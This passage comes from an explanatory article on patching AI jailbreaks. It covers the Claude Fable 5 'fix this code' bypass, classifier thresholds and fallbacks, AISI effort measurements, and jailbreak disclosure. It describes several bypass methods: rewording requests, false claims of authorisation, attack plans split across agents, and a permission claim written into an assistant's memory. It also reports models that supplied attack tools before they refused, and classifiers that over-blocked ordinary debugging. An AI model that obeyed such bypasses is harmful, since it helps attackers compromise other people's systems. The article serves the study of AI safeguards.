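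An instruction can also be enough for a minor habit if an occasional lapse does no harm, such as a coding tool mentioning goblins. It is less adequate for flattery, because people ask ChatGPT for personal advice and may not notice when it is merely agreeing with them.

### Why temporary patches stay

A successful patch removes much of the pressure to repair the cause. Once Google had blocked the word, users could no longer see the offensive label, and few people missed being able to search for gorillas. Repairing the classifier would still have cost money, and lifting the block would have risked another scandal.

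Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that people rarely need to label a gorilla, while a single mistake can do great social damage. She added that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone. Google Photos had 500 million users by 2018. If one in 100 million saw the mistake each year, there would be five cases, any of which could make the news.

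That is a good argument for keeping the block, but it would justify keeping it forever, because however much Google improves the classifier, it can't promise that the mistake will never happen again, and the benefit of restoring the word stays small. The argument also doesn't justify leaving the classifier alone, since poor training data can cause the same mistake in a product that has no block, as happened with the Nest camera. Google says it kept improving its image data, but the block meant that it never had to prove this to the people who had been insulted by the app's labels.

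OpenAI had stronger reasons to look for the cause of the goblins. The habit grew from one model to the next and appeared outside the personality that had started it, so a prompt in one product could not hide it. The company was going to train new models anyway, so correcting the data probably took less extra work than it would for a product whose model rarely changes.

Even after retraining, someone has to check whether the old instruction still has any effect. Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model and to keep running ablations on individual lines. It adopted these checks to catch harmful instructions, but they could also identify instructions that a newer model no longer needs.

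## Where did the failure go when Claude Fable 5 was patched?

Most of the failure moved to programmers with harmless requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found that Claude Fable 5 would uncover security flaws in software if they asked it to fix the code instead of asking it to review the code. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, but it also interrupted ordinary debugging. The classifier sent blocked requests to an older model that could find the same flaws. Two months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, and allowed it to look for flaws in source code.

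### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Bug bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

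One safeguard could make Fable 5's answers less effective, without any notice to the user, if a request seemed to be about developing advanced language models. Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the launch. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone, according to Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026). On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The directive gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'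 nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier.

### "Fix this code"

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request before the directive and describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

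Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both accounts may refer to the same kind of output, since a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw.

CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the government was concerned that if researchers in the US could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Kahn explains that the technique could help an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Someone could therefore submit another organisation's code and learn where it is weak.

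Moussouris considers the behaviour ordinary defensive work, because people who protect software need to ask a model to fix a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests for it. She argued that nobody could meaningfully remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

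Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case for its safeguards and said it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique in general. Amazon used known or planted flaws, and Anthropic described the ones it saw demonstrated as relatively simple. The same request might have drawn on more of Fable 5's skill on harder code, and a comparison limited to the flaws in the report can't rule that out. The government also had a point about the safeguard, since rewording the request had produced help that the classifiers were supposed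 to block.

Politics may also have played a part. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some export controls on AI, questioned whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. Kahn also cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who suggested that Anthropic had inflamed tensions by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat".

### What the new classifier did

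Anthropic worked with the government and other partners to train the new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

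The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic did not give a rate for reworded versions, which matter more to an attacker. In Kanwat's experiments on another guard model, a patch that stopped nearly all sampled attacks still failed against a guided search.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the change. This was hard to avoid because a programmer repairing their own software and an attacker studying someone else's can send the same code with the same three words. A classifier given only the exchange has little to distinguish them by, so it has to allow both or block both.

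When the classifier fires, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report and produce the exploit demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's request after the patch could have received much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked it. The fallback blocks access only to abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks.

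### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless but resemble the ambiguous ones. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A simplified model shows why a company would block requests it believes are harmless. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score s between 0 and 1, and a jailbreak disguises the request so that its score drops by d. The classifier blocks the request if

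s − d ≥ t

where t is the threshold. Suppose a request for an exploit chain scores 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, a disguise gets it through by lowering the score by more than 0.3. With a threshold of 0.3, the disguise has to lower the score by more than 0.6. A weak disguise that takes off only 0.1 would then free requests that score below 0.4, most of which are harmless anyway. The cost is that the classifier now blocks every honest request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

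Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor, getting into the safety margin or slightly beyond it without reaching the most harmful behaviour. This reasoning works only if the score tracks how dangerous the answer is. "Fix this code" sounds much safer than a request to look for security issues, but the answers can reveal the same flaws. A larger margin protects less against rewording that makes a request look safer without making the answer less useful to an attacker.

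### Why a small error rate affects so many people

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its owner can choose between two classifier settings. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
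| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 50,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The last row comes from dividing the harmful requests caught by all the requests blocked:

95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

99 ÷ (99 + 50,000) ≈ 0.2%

The stricter setting catches four more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 11,250 for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request can do and how much a block disrupts the user's work. It isn't worthwhile if the four requests would have produced slightly better spam, but it may be if one would have helped shut down a hospital's computers. A mistaken block is also less disruptive with a fallback than with a refusal, because the user still gets an answer.

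If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would get through at least once 64% of the time under the looser setting and 18% of the time under the stricter one. But attempts may not be independent, because a well-disguised request may work every time under either setting.

A company can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm doesn't interrupt anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitoring method that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. Blocking that many conversations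 would be a serious nuisance, but here the false alarms only add to a list that Claude has ranked by priority for human review. The drawback is that Claude has already answered by the time a conversation is flagged.

### What outside testers measured

Outside testers had trouble measuring Fable 5 even before the suspension. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that the result of a flagged request depended on how the tester reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to learn which model had answered. The API refused flagged requests unless the tester had turned on the fallback.

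A tester could therefore give the same model very different scores depending on how it counted refusals. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran its tests with the fallback on and published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, which does not reflect how much the refusals affect people who ask about science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

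On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required everything sent to Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

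After Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought the model itself had become worse. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), reruns of BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, showed within about a day that the weights were the same but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July versions on the company's own benchmarks.

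| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software: finding faults in running systems | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional work by agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable 5's overall score for software work fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. The drop was concentrated in diagnosing faults from the records that running software produces. That work is much closer to the request in Amazon's report than building new software is. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. The comparison can't prove this, but the pattern fits Anthropic's warning about coding and debugging.

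### Fewer false alarms, and a change of rule

The August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% changed only the separate biology classifier, so it did not help programmers. It mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as how to read a lab result. Anthropic kept blocking professional research because the same work can be beneficial or dangerous. One of its examples is live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

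Anthropic changed the cybersecurity safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives and expected about 60% fewer interruptions in each Claude Code session. It also began letting the public model look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus 4.8.

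Less than three months after the government stopped access to Fable 5 over a way to make it find flaws in code, Anthropic allowed the model's successor to find such flaws on request. This part of the failure disappeared because the company changed its rule and no longer counted the behaviour as a failure. The change supports Moussouris's view that the behaviour was too useful to defenders to block for long. It also suggests that some of the false positives in July came from an overly broad rule, which a more accurate classifier could not have corrected.

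Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt*, doubts that the new line between finding flaws and exploiting them will stop much misuse. Once Fable 5.1 has described a flaw precisely, a weaker model may be able to write the exploit as routine work. For many website flaws, the description practically contains the exploit, while memory-handling flaws usually take more work. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits.

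A test that paddo describes gives this objection some support. Trajectory Labs, a team hired to attack the model, spent 74 hours and made 6,500 requests but failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It obtained four exploits, each with the help of a second, weaker model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had found the same weakness when they split tasks between older models. The effort still suggests that the safeguards slow attackers down.

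### When the fallback is the weaker model

Fallback can also move a failure into the model that takes over. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, which paddo quotes, Anthropic ran its attack tests on Fable 5.1 with the normal safeguards on, so Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests. In one test of coding agents, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded in the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a test with a stronger attacker, 64% of requests went to a weaker model, and every successful attack came through that model rather than through the 2,826 answers Fable 5.1 gave directly. When the models operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened after a fallback.

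These figures don't compare the two models on equal terms, because the classifier sends the most suspicious requests to the fallback model. The system card reports a more direct reason for concern, which is that Fable 5.1 with fallbacks on measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. This happened because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Fallbacks did no harm on a separate prompt-injection benchmark.

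Performance on harmless tasks also still suffered. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design but no cybersecurity, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. The size of the gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. Anthropic's footnote also refers to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so the gap may have been smaller in the released product.

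*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, DeepLearning.AI's article on Claude Opus 5, suggests one reason why a request unrelated to security can still trigger a fallback. The safeguards it describes check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools, and any of these can trigger the fallback. Checking all this helps against prompt injection, but it gives the classifier many more chances to make a mistake in a long task.

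Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early tests across Anthropic's apps, it had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The September and November reductions in cybersecurity blocks aren't quite comparable, because the September figure was for sessions in Claude Code and the November one covered several products. If they were, together they would leave 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of the interruptions that Fable 5 users had experienced.

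Anthropic says the safeguards remained as robust as before. If so, most of the interruptions it removed had been unnecessary for security. Penetration testing and exploit writing still fall back to Opus 4.8, so defenders who need a stronger model for that work have to apply for Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) directs them to a verification programme, where decisions are based on who is asking as well as what they ask. The classifier had no information about who was asking when it assessed the words "fix this code".

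## Does patching ever catch up with the attackers?

Patching has not caught up with attackers so far, but it has made new bypasses much harder to find in a few heavily protected subjects. Elsewhere, attackers still succeed with easy, familiar methods.

### What "whack-a-mole" can mean

The common comparison of patching jailbreaks to whack-a-mole blurs three different situations. New bypasses may keep appearing and be as easy and cheap to find as before, so that each patch delays attackers only until someone repeats the search. They may keep appearing but become harder or more expensive to find, so that patching gradually shuts out attackers with little skill or money. Or they may stop appearing because the developer has closed nearly all the ways through.

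We can't distinguish these situations by counting jailbreaks, because the count depends on how many people are looking for them. A better measure is how much effort it takes to find the next bypass after the developer has fixed the earlier ones, with the attackers' skill, their access and the standard of success held constant. If that effort rises, patching is making attacks harder, but if it stays flat, patching is only delaying them.

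Overlap between separate teams would help to show whether the supply is drying up. Suppose two teams attack the same system independently and each finds ten bypasses. A standard estimate of the total is

total ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If the teams have eight bypasses in common, the estimate is about 12 in total, most of them already known, but if they have only one in common, the estimate is 100. The estimate is usually too low because both teams tend to find the easy bypasses. Making it also requires a rule for when a reworded attack counts as new.

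*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls for published figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long repairs take. Unless the figures also include the hours spent searching, a low count could mean that nobody looked very hard.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The best public data on how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak come from the UK AI Security Institute, which has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes Davies's comparison of two systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on one system and over seven hours on the other.

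AISI's experts spent the ten minutes finding and applying an already public attack, whereas the seven hours included inventing a new one. The 40-fold difference therefore combines two improvements. The public attack that had worked on the first system failed on the second, and a new attack took an expert most of a working day. Both make misuse harder, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

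However, two systems are too few to establish the general pattern that the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* suggests when it describes the time as rising "between model generations". The same team found gaps almost as large in other comparisons that involved no difference in generation.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
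| Release date, two systems six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Type of harm, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

Comparing an older model from a careful developer with a newer one from a careless developer could make safeguards seem to be getting worse. Davies calls time a rough metric and says his team's attacks have become more sophisticated as defences improved. If better attackers need the same number of hours, the safeguards have become stronger. A new method can also make every later search easier, as the institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers did.

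The newer results mostly concern cybersecurity. In spring 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

For GPT-5.6, released that summer, OpenAI reports several rounds of attacks by UK AISI and repairs by OpenAI. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but UK AISI expects to find similar ones with more testing. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Outsiders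 would have none of this access and would probably need longer.

OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, a model under the best of these jailbreaks solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after further repairs. UK AISI was still finding other jailbreaks at that point.

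Anthropic's results look better. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of tests on Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% on the older Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, was about as robust, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Contractors who spent 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 found no universal jailbreak, and another company's automated attacker got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These tests don't show which of the two companies' models are more robust, because the testers, their access and the tasks differed.

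OpenAI says its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also retests each known jailbreak to make sure the fix still works, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These are fixed tests, so they don't measure how long it would take to find the next attack.

There is fair evidence that attacks get harder where a company has invested heavily in preventing them, above all in biology. In cybersecurity, attackers needed six hours to break one OpenAI model's safeguards and broke the next model's "within hours", which is no clear sign that attacks are getting harder. Nothing in either field suggests that attackers have run out of ways to get through.

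### How often is something open?

Even if new bypasses never stop appearing, a developer that repairs them quickly could keep the system closed most of the time. Suppose they arrive at random at an average rate r, and each stays open for an average time t. Then

average number open = r × t

chance that at least one is open = 1 − e^(−rt)

If two new bypasses appear each month and each takes ten days to repair, r × t is 2 × ⅓, or about 0.67, and an attacker who arrives on a random day has a 49% chance of finding a way in.

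| New bypasses per month | Days to repair | Average number open | Chance at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 6% |

Halving the repair time reduces the chance that a bypass is open just as much as halving the rate of discovery, but the two protect against different attackers. Faster repair still leaves 24 openings a year of five days each, and someone who needs a single answer can use any of them. Rarer discovery leaves 12 openings of ten days each, which suits an attacker who needs sustained help. To get the chance below 5% by repair alone, the developer in this example would have to fix each bypass within about 18 hours.

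An attacker may also not care which company's model they use. If four developers' models each had the same 49% chance of being open to attack, independently of one another, at least one would be open 93% of the time.

The repair time has to start when an attacker can first use the bypass, which may be long before the developer hears of it. Suppose nine bypasses in ten reach the developer and stay open for ten days, while an attacker keeps the tenth secret for six months. The average time open is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 180 = 27 days, and the chance that at least one bypass is open rises to 83%. Halving the repair time for the nine reported bypasses would lower that chance only to 78%. In this case, discovering more of the bypasses matters much more than fixing the known ones faster.

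Discoveries aren't really independent either, because one published trick tends to inspire others. If the average number of open bypasses stays the same, this clustering means more days with none open, but more open at once on the days when there are any.

The model fails altogether when there is a technique nobody can patch. The chance that at least one weakness is open is then 100%, however quickly the developer repairs everything else. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model are an extreme case, because every weakness found in them stays open and the number keeps growing. Under Anthropic's draft 0-to-4 scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, graders can raise a rating if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model that would take a long time to patch.

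### What real attackers do

Some of the bypasses that criminals use are close to this unpatchable kind. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on prompt logs that security researchers collected from attackers' machines, where AI coding tools had left them. The attackers usually claimed to have permission, such as by saying that the target was their own equipment or that the work was part of a bug bounty or a security contest. The researchers found no elaborate encodings or optimised strings.

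Other attackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces across sessions, or described it in neutral words. One wrote the claim of permission into the assistant's long-term memory, so it applied to every later conversation. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit divided whole break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted, and the operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

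The models sometimes refused, but often too late or only briefly. One operator got a model to write tools for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model objected more as it emerged that nearly 2,000 Android TVs were involved, but it had already delivered the basic tools. Another attacker ran into refusals while probing an app for weaknesses and switched to a model without safeguards. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users.

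In other logs, models asked novices for proof of authorisation or agreed only to checks that wouldn't change the target's systems. Talos doesn't say how often safeguards worked, and nobody could reliably calculate it from the logs, because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind. Someone who gave up after a refusal would leave little to find. A few of the users may have been doing authorised work.

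The logs are still good evidence that the seven hours of expert effort in UK AISI's biology test is irrelevant to much everyday cybercrime. A false claim of permission takes seconds to write, and it is hard to patch against because honest security workers make the same claim and the model can't check it. Newer models don't necessarily handle such claims better, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted them somewhat more readily than Opus 5 had. The classifiers may still block the request in the public version, Fable 5.1.

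### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can fix only the flaws they know about, and outsiders often have no good way to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argue that the system for reporting jailbreaks is broken even at the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first join a programme that accepts them and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies'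 models may not be free to warn the others. The companies also grade the findings themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play them down.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't provide space to describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

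Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms, but the companies' published rules support much of their case. Their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for lawsuits is more speculative. Secrecy is also useful, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but want the secrecy to be limited. Under their proposal, researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers private but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

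Google argues that a reporting programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The rapid-response experiments support Barton-Cooper and Gleave when new attacks closely resemble a reported one, but they support Google when attackers change their approach.

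After the government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that has fewer restrictions than its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ because of outside pressure, not the size of the risk.

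### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Most proposals for reform borrow from software security. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws, alerted every affected company and coordinated a period of secrecy while they prepare fixes. In July 2026, academics released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. A shared centre makes sense for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also backed paying bounties to people who find ways around AI safeguards.

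AI models differ from ordinary software more in how flaws are repaired than in how they are reported. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that because data shape a machine-learning model, its weaknesses are often harder to pinpoint than flaws in code, although they can be easy to exploit. A program that nobody changes also has a limited number of flaws, so patching could in principle fix them all, but there is no practical limit to the ways someone can phrase a request to a model.

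A company that runs its own AI model can protect every user at once, while an ordinary software patch protects users only once they install it, which can take months. In the summer of 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI used this advantage by alternately attacking and strengthening OpenAI's biology safeguards, meeting about once a week.

Patching hasn't caught up with attackers in software, either. The 2024 position paper *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compared safety training to the cat-and-mouse game of cybersecurity, in which a patch for one attack leaves similar ones open, and called for models designed to be secure from the start. AI has since made it harder for software companies to keep up. Melissa Hathaway, in an article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), argues that AI models are exposing decades of neglected flaws at unprecedented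 speed, upsetting the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

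## When is patching alone an acceptable safety posture?

Patching alone is acceptable when one successful attack does little harm. It can also be acceptable when serious harm would take many successful attacks, provided the developer controls every copy of the model and can stop an attacker in time. Patching alone is therefore usually acceptable for a customer-service bot, but not for an open-weight release of a dangerous model.

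When a developer relies on patches alone, it knows the model will produce some harmful output and counts on the wrapper to stop it. Few companies would describe their products this way, because most also train their models to refuse. But Fable 5 came close to relying on patches alone in cybersecurity, since Mythos 5, which has the same weights, does the work that Fable 5's classifiers block.

### The arguments on each side

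Anthropic makes the fullest case for relying heavily on wrappers, and its case doesn't depend on them being unbreakable. It expects people to find jailbreaks, probably including universal ones eventually. It tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them require a lot of effort, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down any that work.

A wrapper also suits a developer that may have set the wrong limits on its model. Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the export-control directive, and two months later it changed its rules to let the public model look for flaws in source code. Restoring that ability would have been harder if Anthropic had removed it from the weights. Using a wrapper also avoided the side effects of retraining, such as the bad behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found appeared only in response to certain cues.

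Patching also benefits harmless users, because the developer can release the rest of a model that it would otherwise have to withhold. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organized the open letter asking for Fable 5's return, according to Fortune (2026). Its signers were concerned about defenders, who had lost one of their best tools.

The main argument against relying on patches alone is that the model keeps the ability the patch is meant to block. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of their training data partly because no wrapper can protect a copy that someone else runs. Willison's objection that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security is strongest where a single missed attack is enough to cause serious harm. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls wrapper filters soft guardrails and argues that agents need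 hard boundaries because they take actions as well as produce text. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death" if someone got around the safety measures in science and biology.

Willison and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because Willison is mostly concerned with agents and Anthropic with weapons projects that require many answers from a model. A developer can be right to rely on a wrapper for one product but not for another.

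### Five conditions

Whether a patch-only regime is acceptable depends on:

- the worst harm that one success can do
- the number of successes an attacker needs
- whether the developer will detect misuse in time to respond
- whether the developer controls every copy of the model
- what equally capable models without protection already offer

The number of successes needed and the speed of detection matter most in combination. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, attempts are independent, and the developer bans the attacker after n of them. The chance of getting at least k answers is then

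P = 1 − Σ C(n, j) × sʲ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n attempts succeed. The table uses an s of 3%, close to the rate Gray Swan measured for single attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | Banned after 10 attempts | Banned after 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs one answer | 26% | 78% |
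| Attacker needs five answers | About 1 in 185,000 | 1.7% |

Early detection helps in both rows, but it helps far more when the attacker needs several answers. A universal jailbreak removes most of that advantage, because the attempts are no longer independent. Opening new accounts also weakens the protection, because the limit on attempts has to apply to the person, not to each account.

Detection also helps only if there is still harm to prevent. A ban can interrupt a weapons project that takes months of laboratory work, but it can't reverse a bank transfer. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic set up a team to watch its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, so mitigation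 would begin after the harm had started.

Controlling copies of the model is simpler. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers meets this condition as long as nobody steals the weights.

The comparison with other models is the easiest condition to misuse, because any developer can use a careless competitor as an excuse. Anthropic argued that its safeguards reduced Fable 5's risks to about those of models already on the market, but some models on the market have very weak safeguards. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous subject tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. If DeepSeek's model can give equally good help with a task, a filter on another model prevents little, but the filter can still help with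 tasks that DeepSeek's model does less well.

### Four systems

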